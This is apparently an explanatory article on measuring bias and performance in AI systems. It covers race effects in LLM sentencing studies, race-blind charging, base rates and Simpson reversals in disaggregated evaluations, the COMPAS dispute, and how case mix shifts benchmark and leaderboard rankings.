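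*Large language models (LLMs) as jurors* (2025) used three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, to repeat an experiment on human mock jurors. The cases were about sexual assault, and the study examined the effects of the defendant's race and social status, the number of allegations and the delay in reporting, but not the victim's race. *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?*, a sentencing audit of six models, varied only the defendant's sexual orientation. Heterosexual defendants received longer sentences on average, mostly in cases where sexual orientation was relevant to the story. Neither design could detect whether a model gave less weight to some victims than to others.

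The best-known result on language models and the death penalty also concerns only the defendant. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested twelve versions of older models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The models read statements by hypothetical defendants who had committed first-degree murder, then chose a sentence for them. Some statements were in African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of people enslaved in the United States, and others were in standard American English. The models chose death significantly more often for the speakers of African American English, although the prompts never mentioned race.

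Those models are now several generations old, so the finding is better treated as history than as a description of current systems, but its lesson about method still applies. The more recent of these models gave mainly positive descriptions of African Americans when Hofmann and colleagues asked about them directly, but very negative ones when dialect was the only clue to race. Training on human feedback, which developers use to make answers more acceptable, widened this gap. An audit that only adds the words "the victim is Black" could miss an effect in the same way, because real files convey a victim's race through names, neighbourhoods and quoted speech.

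### Do models think better of victims?

Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, varied whether a person was a victim at all. Psychologists have found that people rate someone as more moral after that person has been wronged, which they call the *virtuous victim effect*. In one of Liu's stories, a student lends an iPad to a classmate, who either returns it or breaks it. The student behaves identically in both versions, so the outcome should not affect judgements of the student's character.

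All five models rated the student's moral character higher when the iPad was broken. The increase on a nine-point scale ranged from 0.5 for DeepSeek V3.1 to 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 0.5 among people in an earlier experiment. These figures come from a single story, with ten valid answers for each version.

A second story, about a sexual assault, was less informative. Several models refused to answer some versions, and ChatGPT 5 Instant gave the woman the maximum score of 9 whether or not she was a victim, so being a victim could not raise her score. People tend to rate a victim less favourably if she had consented to some intimacy before the assault. Liu found no such penalty among the models that answered, but their strong tendency to give scores near the maximum could have hidden one.

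Some psychologists think that people see victims as more virtuous because this motivates them to help the victim and punish the offender. If models raised their opinion of some victims more than others, this could produce a victim-race effect in sentencing. Liu's experiment doesn't test that idea, because it didn't vary the victim's race and it measured opinions of character rather than punishment.

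### Changing both races at once

To detect a victim-race effect and see whether it depends on the defendant's race, an auditor has to present the same case with every combination of defendant and victim race. JudiFair, the dispatch audit and JuryBench don't do this. The website *A Data Visualization Experiment* does, for twelve models but only one case.

In that case, two 30-year-old men have an altercation in a parking lot. One shoves the other, who draws a knife and stabs him once. The attacker stays and calls for help, but the victim dies that night, and the attacker is convicted of voluntary manslaughter. Only the men's races change between versions. The site shows each model's sentences for each combination of races and measures bias as the largest gap between any two, in standard deviations.

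This is the right basic design, but one case is too few to support general conclusions about a model. The facts also leave room for a claim of self-defence, and the effect of race in such a case might not carry over to a robbery or a planned murder. The bias measure is the largest of many gaps, which will be above zero from random variation alone. It also doesn't show whether the defendant's race, the victim's race or the pairing is responsible. Averages for each combination are more useful for separating these effects.

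None of these studies establishes or rules out a victim-race effect in language models across a range of American criminal cases. The Chinese results justify testing for one, since they show that the sentence a model gives a defendant can depend on who the victim is.

### Hiding the race of everyone involved

A California law passed in 2022 requires prosecutors to make their first charging decision from a police report that doesn't reveal the race of the people involved. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes bc2, a program that uses a language model to remove this information. At least half of California's prosecutors' offices use bc2, and it processed more than 119,000 cases in 2025. The model only edits the report, and a human prosecutor still makes the decision.

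The law requires offices to remove names, mentions of race or ethnicity, and descriptions of skin colour for everyone involved, victims as well as suspects. bc2 replaces a name such as Jane Doe with a label such as "[Victim 3]", so that the prosecutor can still follow who did what. It also removes addresses, neighbourhoods, hairstyles and eye colour, which the law does not require. In a test on 1,067 police reports, 3.3% still contained at least one item that the law requires offices to remove.

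Readers might still guess an arrested suspect's race after those words are removed. To test this, the researchers had a language model score each report for clues to the suspect's race, such as clothing or places, and used the scores to predict whether the suspect was white. They then compared pairs of reports from the same county, one with a white suspect and one with a non-white suspect, and measured how often the white suspect was rated more likely to be white. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

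| Information available | Correct ranking |
|---|---|
| Full report | 82% |
| After the removals required by law | 70% |
| After bc2's additional removals | 63% |
| Only the alleged offence, the county's population and basic features of the report | 53% |

The additional removals therefore eliminated about 43% of the clues left after the legal minimum. But Walia and colleagues ran this test only for the person arrested, and did not measure how well a prosecutor could guess the victim's race from the same reports.

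The answer could differ between the victim and the suspect. Police reports often quote victims at length, and the researchers think that programs should usually leave a victim's words unchanged, even when they are in African American English, because a prosecutor needs an accurate account of what happened. Such a quotation could reveal the victim's race but much less about the suspect's. Using the same test to predict the victim's race would measure this leak, provided the original reports record it.

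This matters because much of the victim-race effect in Georgia came from decisions prosecutors made after a conviction. A prosecutor choosing the first charges also has to judge how seriously to take the harm to a victim, and masking could reduce any direct effect of the victim's race at that stage. The researchers recently finished a randomised trial of how race-blind review affects charging, but this paper doesn't give the results.

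## Why does the same AI system score differently on groups with different base rates?

A counterfactual audit gives an AI system every case twice, so the groups it compares have the same case mix. Most tests of accuracy use real cases instead. A *disaggregated evaluation* reports an AI system's performance separately for each group. A gap between the groups may arise because one group's cases are harder, although researchers commonly read it as a sign of unfairness.

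Here is an invented example, in which a system handles clear and ambiguous cases from two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clear cases | 95% | 96% |
| Accuracy on ambiguous cases | 70% | 72% |
| Share of cases that are clear | 80% | 40% |
| Overall accuracy | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The system does better for group B on both kinds of case but 8.4 points worse overall, which is a Simpson reversal. Someone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the system handles group B's cases badly.

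A difference in base rates can have the same effect, because the people with an outcome and the people without it are also two strata. A system's *sensitivity* is the share of people with the outcome whom it identifies. Its *specificity* is the share of people without the outcome whom it correctly clears. If p is the base rate:

accuracy = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × specificity

A system with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity is right 87% of the time in a group with a 10% base rate, but 75% of the time in a group with a 50% base rate.

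Accuracy can be misleading when groups have different base rates. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* reports that a model predicting which emergency patients a hospital will admit was 78.6% accurate for Black patients and 75.0% accurate for white patients. Yet the model identified only 53.5% of the Black patients whom the hospital admitted, compared with 64.7% of the white ones. Its specificity was 88.6% for Black patients and 82.9% for white patients. These figures imply that the hospital admitted about 28% of the Black patients and 44% of the white patients. If both groups had the overall admission rate of 37%, and the model's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, its accuracy would be about 75.5% for Black patients and 76.1% for white patients, so the apparent advantage for Black patients comes from their lower base rate.

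Base rates rarely explain all of the difference in a system's scores. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), a system that looked for enlarged hearts was between 61% and 92% accurate across patient subgroups with base rates from 8% to 61%. A system that never reported an enlarged heart would be right 92% of the time at the lowest base rate and 39% at the highest. But the first system's sensitivity, which a change in base rate alone would not affect, also differed significantly in 6 of 17 subgroups.

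### Three ways in which groups can differ

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) classifies the differences between groups by how they arise. A predictive model predicts an outcome from recorded facts about a case, called *covariates*.

Under *covariate shift*, the groups have different mixes of recorded facts, but people with the same facts have the same chance of the outcome in every group. For example, one group of patients might be older, while age affects risk the same way in every group.

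Under *outcome shift*, the groups have the same mix of recorded facts, but people with the same recorded facts have different chances of the outcome depending on their group, because of something unrecorded. For example, two patients of the same age and blood pressure could face different risks because one breathes polluted air.

*Label shift* means an outcome is more common in one group than another but looks the same in both. A lung disease, for example, might affect more people in one group while producing the same shadows on everyone's X-rays. Pfohl and colleagues also consider the opposite case, where the outcome is equally common in both groups but looks different, and combinations of these patterns.

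Even the best possible predictor generally performs unequally across groups with different base rates. It gives each person's true probability of the outcome given the recorded facts, but it still makes mistakes because those facts don't determine what will happen. Predicting an outcome that has a 95% chance will be right 95% of the time, but only 60% of the time if the chance is 60%. A group with more people near 50% will therefore have lower accuracy, however much data the developer collects. None of the patterns that Pfohl and colleagues studied guarantees equal average performance. A developer who already had the best predictor could equalise accuracy only by getting new information about people in the lower-scoring group or by making predictions worse for the other group.

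### The controlled comparison

To separate such differences from other causes, Pfohl and colleagues compare each group with the whole population, after giving the population the group's case mix:

controlled gap = the group's score − the whole population's score reweighted to the group's mix

Suppose each group in the invented example has 1,000 cases. Across both groups, the system is right on 95.3% of the clear cases and 71.5% of the ambiguous ones. If the population had group B's mix of 40% clear and 60% ambiguous cases, its score would be 81.0%. Group B actually scores 81.6%, so its controlled gap is +0.6 points. In a plain comparison, group B is 4.2 points below the population's unweighted score of 85.8%.

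The controlled gap understates how far apart the two groups are, because the population includes group B's own cases. With group B's mix, group A would score 80.0%, 1.6 points lower than group B. For the same reason, a group that makes up nearly the whole population always has a controlled gap close to zero.

Real cases have too many recorded facts to sort into a few strata. Pfohl and colleagues therefore train a second model to estimate, from those facts, the probability that a case belongs to the group, and use that probability as the case's weight. In the example, a third of the clear cases and three quarters of the ambiguous ones come from group B, so weights of 1/3 and 3/4 reproduce group B's mix exactly. These weights can't exceed 1, whereas direct standardisation can give a few unusual cases very large weights.

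The evaluator must also choose what to control for. According to Pfohl and colleagues, the right choice depends on how the groups differ:

| Pattern | What removes the gap for the best possible predictor |
|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Controlling for the recorded facts |
| Label shift | Controlling for the outcome, if the model doesn't use group membership |
| Outcome shift | Controlling for the predicted risk, if the model does use group membership |

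Controlling for predicted risk tests whether people with the same score have the outcome equally often in each group, but not whether the scores predict the outcome well.

### Simulations and census data

Pfohl and colleagues tested these rules in seven simulated settings, each with 50,000 training cases and 20,000 test cases. The results generally matched the theory. For models without access to group membership, controlling for the recorded facts removed the gap under covariate shift and when the groups' recorded facts overlapped so little that a model could infer each person's group. Controlling for the outcome removed the gap only under label shift, and only when the model didn't use group membership.

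Telling the model each person's group generally improved its predictions in the other settings, but often raised sensitivity while lowering specificity, or the reverse. Adding race to the hospital model's inputs left its accuracy for Black patients almost unchanged, at 78.8%, but reduced its sensitivity from 53.5% to 43.2%, so it would have missed more of the Black patients who needed a bed.

The researchers then applied the method to two prediction tasks with Californian census survey data from 2013 to 2018. The first was to predict whether a working adult earned more than $50,000 a year, using about 950,000 records. The base rate was 50% for white people, 33% for Black people and 20% for Hispanic people. The second was to predict whether someone with an income below $30,000 had public health insurance, using about 730,000 records. The base rate was 51% for Black people and 30% for white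 people.

The recorded facts explained more of the performance gaps for income than for health insurance. In the insurance task, adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group, so people with the same recorded age, schooling, disability and employment must have had different chances of being insured depending on their race or ethnicity. The income data may have left less unexplained because they included occupation and weekly hours, which strongly affect pay.

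Explaining a gap does not justify it. Occupation may itself reflect discrimination, just as the choice of major may have at Berkeley.

### When the controlled comparison misleads

Pfohl and colleagues warn that a model with terrible predictions can pass their test, which controls for the recorded facts. Under covariate shift, any model that ignores group membership will pass, because it makes the same mistakes on the same kinds of case in every group.

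In the invented example, suppose that better training data would raise accuracy on ambiguous cases to 85% for both groups. Group A would then score 93.0% and group B 89.4%, cutting the gap from 8.4 points to 3.6. More than half of the original gap was therefore avoidable, but the controlled comparison attributes it to the case mix. Group B has three quarters of the ambiguous cases, so most of the errors caused by poor training affect its members. The plain comparison at least shows that they are getting worse service, which is a good reason to report both comparisons, as Pfohl and colleagues recommend.

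*Selection bias*, where the data leave out some people for reasons related to what the study measures, can invalidate both comparisons. In one simulation, Pfohl and colleagues kept 80% of the people without the outcome in both groups, but only 50% of those with the outcome in one group and 25% in the other. In the remaining data, people whose true risk was 50% would appear to have a risk of 38% in the first group and 24% in the second. A model trained on these data would learn the wrong risks and still appear accurate when tested on the same data, so finding the error requires outside knowledge of who is missing.

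Bias in the steps that produce a system's data can even inflate its score for a disadvantaged minority group, so a high score is weak evidence that the system serves that group well. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* illustrates this risk with a model that predicts persistent opioid use. Given one patient who developed the problem and one who didn't, the model ranked the pair correctly 93% of the time among Black patients and 86% among white patients.

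### Gaps in medical imaging and speech recognition

Adjusting for case mix has explained some gaps in real systems but not others. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that AI systems reading chest X-rays consistently underdiagnosed patients from under-served groups. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) asked how much of this was due to the mix of patients in the test data.

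In one of the two datasets Glocker and colleagues used, the system wrongly gave a clean result to 23% of Black patients with abnormal scans and 20% of white patients with abnormal scans. The Black patients were several years younger on average. When Glocker and colleagues resampled the test data so that the groups matched in age and disease prevalence, the rate was 20% for both. Changing the share of healthy patients would not by itself change the error rate among ill patients, so differences in age or type of illness probably mattered more.

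The same adjustment did not narrow the racial gap in detecting *pleural effusion*, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Before resampling, the system detected it in 77% of the white patients who had it and 71% of the Black patients who had it. After resampling, the figures were 78% and 72%. Something other than age and disease prevalence must explain the gap, whether in the images, the recorded diagnoses or the model.

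Even where resampling closed the gap, a larger share of ill Black patients in the original data had received a result showing no illness. A hospital with similar patients would have the same problem, whatever its statistical explanation.

In *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) tested three speech recognition systems on recordings of 593 people giving commands to a smart speaker. The systems made about twice as many errors with men's words as with women's, but the men were far more likely than the women to be African American. When Herron and colleagues compared men and women of the same age band, ethnicity, first language and social background, they found no significant difference between the sexes. A puzzling gap between age groups of middle-aged adults also disappeared, but the systems were still less accurate for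 Black speakers than for others.

The result for men and women is less certain than the result for Black speakers. The researchers estimate that detecting a ten-point difference in error rates takes about 35 speakers in each group, and splitting 593 people by five characteristics leaves many groups smaller than that. The gap between the sexes also varied widely across combinations of characteristics, so the study could have missed a small average difference.

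Adjustment can also widen a gap. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) used the same recordings to test versions of Whisper, a family of speech recognition models. Adjusting for background noise increased the measured gap between ethnic groups in all 34 combinations of model and compression level, by 15% on average, because differences in noise had masked part of the disparity.

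### COMPAS and the limits of equal treatment

The best-known dispute over base rates concerns COMPAS, a commercial system that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Northpointe, the company that sold it, based the scores partly on a questionnaire, and Broward County in Florida used them in deciding whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared scores from 2013 and 2014 with later arrests. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts behind this table, in which "higher risk" means a score of 5 or more out of 10:

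| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested within two years | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Rated higher risk | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not rearrested | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| Rated low risk, among those rearrested | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Rearrested, among those rated higher risk | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| Overall accuracy | 63.8% | 67.0% |

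ProPublica objected that Black defendants who were not rearrested were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated higher-risk (the *false positive rate*), while white defendants who were rearrested were more likely than Black ones to be rated low-risk (the *false negative rate*). The small difference in overall accuracy hides these two large differences, which go in opposite directions. This is not a Simpson reversal, because COMPAS was more accurate for Black defendants among those rearrested and less accurate for them among the rest.

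Northpointe replied that a higher-risk rating meant about the same for both groups, since roughly 60% of the people in each group who received one were later rearrested. A reanalysis by Anthony Flores, Christopher Lowenkamp and Kristin Bechtel, as summarised by the Crime and Justice Institute, also found no evidence that COMPAS predicted less well for one race. ProPublica answered that even if higher-risk ratings were equally accurate for both groups, the mistakes could still harm one group much more than the other.

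Both sides described the data correctly. With base rates this different, COMPAS could not have satisfied both. The reason is a formula that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × sensitivity

Here p is the base rate and v is the share of people rated higher risk who are rearrested. For Black defendants, the formula gives 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72, or about 45%. For white defendants, it gives 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52, or about 23%.

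If v (the share of defendants rated higher risk who were rearrested) and the sensitivity had both equaled the average for all defendants in each group, the false positive rate would still have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, only because of the base rates. If COMPAS had had the same error rates for both groups, about 67% of the Black defendants rated higher risk would have been rearrested, compared with 56% of the white ones. The rating would then have overstated white defendants' risk relative to Black defendants'.

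A hypothetical score shows how unequal errors can arise without any bias. Everyone has either a 70% or a 30% chance of rearrest, and the score correctly identifies each person's chance. Group A has 60 people with a 70% chance out of 100, and Group B has 30 out of 100. In Group A, 18 of the 46 people who are not rearrested have the high score (39%), compared with 9 of 58 in Group B (16%). The score is equally *calibrated* for the two groups, meaning that people with the same score have the same rearrest rate in both. If a high score counts as a prediction of rearrest and a low score as a prediction of no rearrest, the score is also right 70% of the time in each group.

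*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) explains that when base rates differ between groups, a system cannot have both equal predictive values and equal false positive and false negative rates unless it separates the two outcomes perfectly. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) states the corresponding result for calibration.

Within these limits, calibration and equal error rates are sometimes compatible. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) adjusted the COMPAS scores so that they stayed calibrated while the high-risk and low-risk labels had equal error rates. This is consistent with the formula because the average risk of people labelled "high-risk" then has to be higher in one group than in the other. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) instead measured error from the scores rather than the labels, and found that equalising those errors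 did sacrifice calibration.

The philosophy paper *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) also argues against treating equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, and points out that base rates differ far more between men and women than between races. By Northpointe's own standard, COMPAS had a clearer problem with sex than with race. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of the women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. The same rating therefore overstated women's risk relative to men's, and a judge who didn't know this would have treated women too harshly.

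Among Black defendants, COMPAS rated 58.8% as higher risk and 51.4% were rearrested. Among white defendants, it rated 34.8% as higher risk and 39.4% were rearrested. *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) calls this harsher treatment of Black defendants. But the invented score has the same discrepancy, rating 60% of one group as high risk against a base rate of 54%, and 30% of the other against 42%. The discrepancy is therefore no better proof of bias than the unequal error rates are.

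### The dispute over rearrest

More recent criticism concerns the data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica's two-year dataset mistakenly kept too many people who had reoffended. Correcting the error lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45% to about 36%. If the false positive and false negative rates stayed the same, about 52% of the people rated higher risk would have been rearrested, not 61%. Selecting on the outcome in this way distorts base rates and predictive values but has much less effect on false positive and false negative rates. The correction therefore affects ProPublica's main finding less than it affects the figures supporting Northpointe's position.

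The deeper objection is that arrest records are a biased measure of crime, as they are in predictive policing. If policing accounts for part of the difference in base rates, a score that predicts arrests equally well for both groups would overstate Black defendants' risk of committing a crime. Northpointe's defence would then fail even by its own standard, and the false positive rates would be unreliable too. Buyl and De Bie conclude that nobody can measure the fairness of COMPAS without an unbiased record of who reoffended. They are right about fairness in predicting crime, but arrest records are enough to measure how well COMPAS predicted arrests.

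Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reject the usual defence based on base rates, arguing that no reliable data show who commits crimes, only who gets arrested. Fairness constraints that seem to reduce accuracy may therefore reduce only the accuracy of predicting arrests, a biased measure of crime. From their causal analysis, they conclude that race raises risk scores and that models such as COMPAS worsen the bias in the data.

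The argument about accuracy is sound, but it shows only that fairness might not reduce accuracy, since nobody has the unbiased data needed to check. The finding that models amplify bias needs more caution. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai call ProPublica's data the "training dataset" for COMPAS, but ProPublica assembled those data from scores and court records after the system was already in use. Training other models on those data can show how those models behave, but not how much bias Northpointe added to COMPAS.

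ProPublica also tried to isolate the effect of race by adjusting for age, sex, criminal history, the current charge and later rearrest. It reported that, after these adjustments, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to receive a higher-risk score. That figure comes from an odds ratio of 1.61 and applies to men aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no later rearrest. Their chance of a higher-risk score is about 18% if they are white and 26% if they are Black. COMPAS also used questionnaire answers that ProPublica's regression omits, so those answers, rather than race itself, could explain the remaining difference. That would not settle whether the answers were legitimate grounds for keeping someone in jail.

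Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doubts that statistics of this kind show much about how people fare. A COMPAS score affected a defendant only through what a judge did with it. If judges in Broward County ignored the scores, the unequal error rates harmed nobody. If judges followed the scores more closely for Black defendants, the harm was greater than ProPublica's table suggests. Measuring the harm would require comparing judges' decisions with and without the scores.

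## When can the mix of test cases change which AI system ranks first?

A difference in case mix can make an AI system look worse for one group of people than for another. It can also distort a comparison between two systems, but only in some kinds of test. Most benchmarks give every system the same questions, so the case mix is the same for all of them. On such a benchmark, a system that is more accurate than another on every kind of question is also more accurate overall, provided that each question has the same weight for both.

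*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using software, on the kind of program that companies use to manage customer records. All 16 systems attempted the same 555 tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash came first overall, with a success rate of 83.6%. It also had the highest rate on the easy tasks (88.4%), the medium ones (81.7%) and the hard ones (79.7%), so at those rates it would have come first with any mix of the three.

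The lower places depended more on the mix of tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied overall, with 451 successes each. But Sonnet 5 completed 117 of the 148 hard tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 110, so a test with a larger share of hard tasks would have put Sonnet 5 ahead.

### Systems that answer different questions

A Simpson reversal becomes possible when the systems answer different questions. In this invented example, system A gets mostly hard questions and system B mostly easy ones:

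| Correct answers | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 90 of 100 (90%) | 765 of 900 (85%) |
| Hard questions | 450 of 900 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| All questions | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 805 of 1,000 (80.5%) |

A scored higher than B on both kinds of question but 26.5 points lower overall. If half of each system's questions had been easy, A would have scored 70% and B 62.5%.

Systems can be tested on different mixes of cases even if nobody designed the test that way. Users of a live service choose which system gets each request, and a company's logs contain only the requests its customers sent. Developers sometimes report results on only part of a benchmark. A system can also change its case mix by skipping or refusing questions.

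Suppose A and B take a test with 100 easy and 100 hard questions, and their accuracy on the questions they answer is the same as in the table. A answers everything and gets 140 of 200 right, or 70%. B answers all the easy questions but only 10 of the hard ones, and gets 89 of 110 right, or 81%. Counting skipped questions as wrong scores both systems on the same 200 questions, and B's score falls to 44.5%. This scoring is reasonable if users needed those answers, but too harsh if B was right to decline.

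*AgentLens* (2026) checked for a similar problem among AI agents that write software. It rated the quality of each model's work only on tasks that model had solved, so a weaker model's rating might have been based on easier tasks. When it repeated the comparison on the 22 of 47 tasks that all eight models had solved at least once, the models ranked in the same order. This is probably because the quality of successful work did not correlate with task difficulty. A difference in case mix can't distort a comparison if the strata have the same average outcome. However, the 22 shared tasks did not cover the full range of difficulty, so the check could have missed a problem on the hardest tasks.

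Even when the questions are the same, some measures allow a reversal. *Precision* is the share of the items a system flags that it was right to flag. Suppose two systems look for fraud in the same card payments and bank transfers:

| Flagged items that were fraud | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Card payments | 9 of 10 (90%) | 85 of 100 (85%) |
| Bank transfers | 50 of 100 (50%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
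| All flagged items | 59 of 110 (54%) | 89 of 110 (81%) |

Both systems examined every payment and transfer, but precision counts only the items that each one flagged. In *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trace a related problem to the number a measure divides by. Accuracy divides by the number of questions, which is the same for every system, while precision divides by a number that depends on the system's answers. They study training, where developers often improve a model's average score on single examples, although the final test pools the counts from all of them. They show that for precision and some other common measures, including the BLEU score for machine translation, a model's average score can rise while its pooled score falls.

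### The search for a real reversal

AI coding agents are a good place to look for a real case because they work on different projects. An agent submits a *pull request*, a proposed change to a project's code, and the people who run the project decide whether to merge it.

*Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to documenting a reversal. It covers 33,596 pull requests from five agents. Projects merged 53.8% of the requests that credited a human co-author, compared with 79.8% of those that the agents made alone. Yet co-authored requests from Copilot were merged more often than those it made alone, by 41.2 percentage points, and the same was true for Devin, by 33.5 points. The pooled rates favored requests made by agents alone because Codex made 64.9% of all requests, had a high merge rate and rarely credited a human.

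The researchers call this a textbook case of Simpson's paradox, but it doesn't clearly meet the strict definition, because the differences for the other three agents were small and could have gone in either direction. The comparison is also between work done with and without a human, not between AI systems.

The figures for each agent were also an unreliable guide to the value of human help. When Yu and colleagues compared requests within the same project, Devin's gap shrank from 33.5 points to 1.6. Copilot's gap within projects was still 36.2 points, but it fell to 4.8 among requests that contained more than one saved set of changes. Neither the 1.6-point gap nor the 4.8-point gap was statistically significant.

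*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that acceptance rates for 7,156 pull requests differed by 29 points between types of task, so differences in the agents' mix of tasks could easily distort their overall rates. Claude Code led in documentation (92.3%) and new features (72.6%), but Cursor led in fixes (80.4%). In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), the overall ranking broadly matched the rankings by task. Codex had the highest rate for most types of task, while Copilot had the lowest overall rate (45%) and low rates for most types.

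One comparison hints at a disagreement between studies. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* puts Codex ahead of Claude, but *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimates that the odds of a merge were 1.93 times as high for Claude as for Codex. The latter difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18), and a disagreement between two studies is not a reversal within one set of data.

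None of these studies documents a Simpson reversal between two AI systems. Companies' private logs may well contain such reversals. If customers take their hardest problems to the best system, its overall success rate could fall below that of a weaker system that handles routine work.

### When each system is better at something

More often, each system is better at some kinds of question, and the mix of the test decides which comes first. Suppose A scores 90% on easy questions and 50% on hard ones, while B scores 80% and 65%. Both now answer the same questions:

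| Share of easy questions | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82% | 77% |
| 60% | 74% | 74% |
| 50% | 70% | 72.5% |
| 20% | 58% | 68% |

System A scores 10 points higher than system B on easy questions and 15 points lower on hard ones. The two systems tie overall when 60% of the questions are easy. A ranks first if the share of easy questions is higher than that, and B ranks first if it is lower. This change in ranking is not a Simpson reversal, because neither system is better at both kinds of question.

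The lead can also change without any change in the questions. Suppose the test has 700 easy questions and 300 hard ones. If every question counts equally, A wins 78% to 75.5%. If the evaluator scores each category separately and then averages the two scores, B wins 72.5% to 70%. Statisticians call the first method a *micro-average* and the second a *macro-average*.

Averaging over questions makes sense when the test resembles the work the system will do. Averaging over categories stops the largest category from dominating, but the result then depends on how the evaluator drew the categories. If the evaluator split the easy questions into two categories and each system had the same accuracy in both, easy questions would have two thirds of the weight and A would win again, by 76.7% to 75%. Small categories can also magnify chance variation, as they can with standardised rates.

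*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes an agent's performance on a fixed benchmark from its performance on the wider range of tasks people might give it. Repeating each task gives a more precise estimate of benchmark performance, but it can't correct for an unrepresentative mix of tasks or show which weights are right.

Real benchmarks differ widely in their mix of subjects. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) presents BenchHub, a collection of 839,000 questions from 54 benchmarks, labelled by subject and skill. Humanities and social science make up only 25.5% of the questions in Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, but more than half of those in two other general benchmarks, MMLU and MixEval. The Korean version of MMLU is mostly science and technology (76.1%), so a model's scores in English and Korean differ partly because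 the two versions have different mixes of subjects.

The researchers gave the same questions to 15 models that anyone can download. Of the 105 possible pairs of models, 29.5% changed order between the science category and the art and sports category, so the ranking depends on how much weight each category gets. A Simpson reversal was impossible because all the models answered the same questions. Some of the changes were probably due to chance, since many models had similar scores. Among pairs within five points of each other overall, the median difference was only 1.2 points.

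They also built tests of 1,000 questions with four different mixes of questions, including those of MixEval and Chatbot Arena. A model's accuracy in English varied by 3.4 points on average across the four mixes, nearly three times that median difference. When they chose questions to suit a legal chatbot, the top two models swapped places.

### Rankings based on users' votes

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, differs from an ordinary benchmark because its users supply the questions. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each model a strength π:

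probability that model i beats model j = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Both models in a vote answer the same prompt, so if users preferred one model to another in every language, the preferred model would win most of the direct contests between the two. But the scores also depend on each model's contests with other models, which can involve different prompts at different times, so the preferred model can still rank lower.

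*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found large differences in which models the Arena tested and when. The Arena selected models from OpenAI or Google at daily rates of up to 34%, about ten times the highest rate for the non-profit lab Allen AI. Unequal selection would mostly just make some scores less precise if the mix of prompts stayed the same, but it changed. Russian prompts, for instance, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. The Arena had almost or entirely stopped selecting 205 of its 243 public models, so those models' scores reflected an older mix.

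To test how this could affect rankings, the researchers simulated four models and two types of task. Model B, for example, beat model D 90% of the time on the first type but only 20% of the time on the second. Most of the early contests used the first type and most of the later ones used the second. When D left halfway through, the final ranking differed from the one in which all four models stayed, although their abilities were the same. Because the win rates were invented, the simulation shows that a changing mix of tasks can change the ranking, but not how often this happens. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena.

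A change in the mix matters more when models are better at some kinds of test case than others, and developers can also train a model for a particular mix. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a small model with different amounts of Arena data, then compared them with a rival on a test built from Arena prompts. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the time. When Arena data made up 70% of the training data, the model won 49.9% of the time, while its score on MMLU fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%.

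*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, May 2026) analyzed 89,193 Arena votes that had a winner, covering 52 models and 116 languages, and ranked the models separately for different languages and tasks. Grok-4 was among the top five overall but came last for the Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hausa. The top five models' places in the language-family rankings differed from their overall places by 5 to 14 on average. The order changes between strata, but the paper doesn't report a Simpson reversal.

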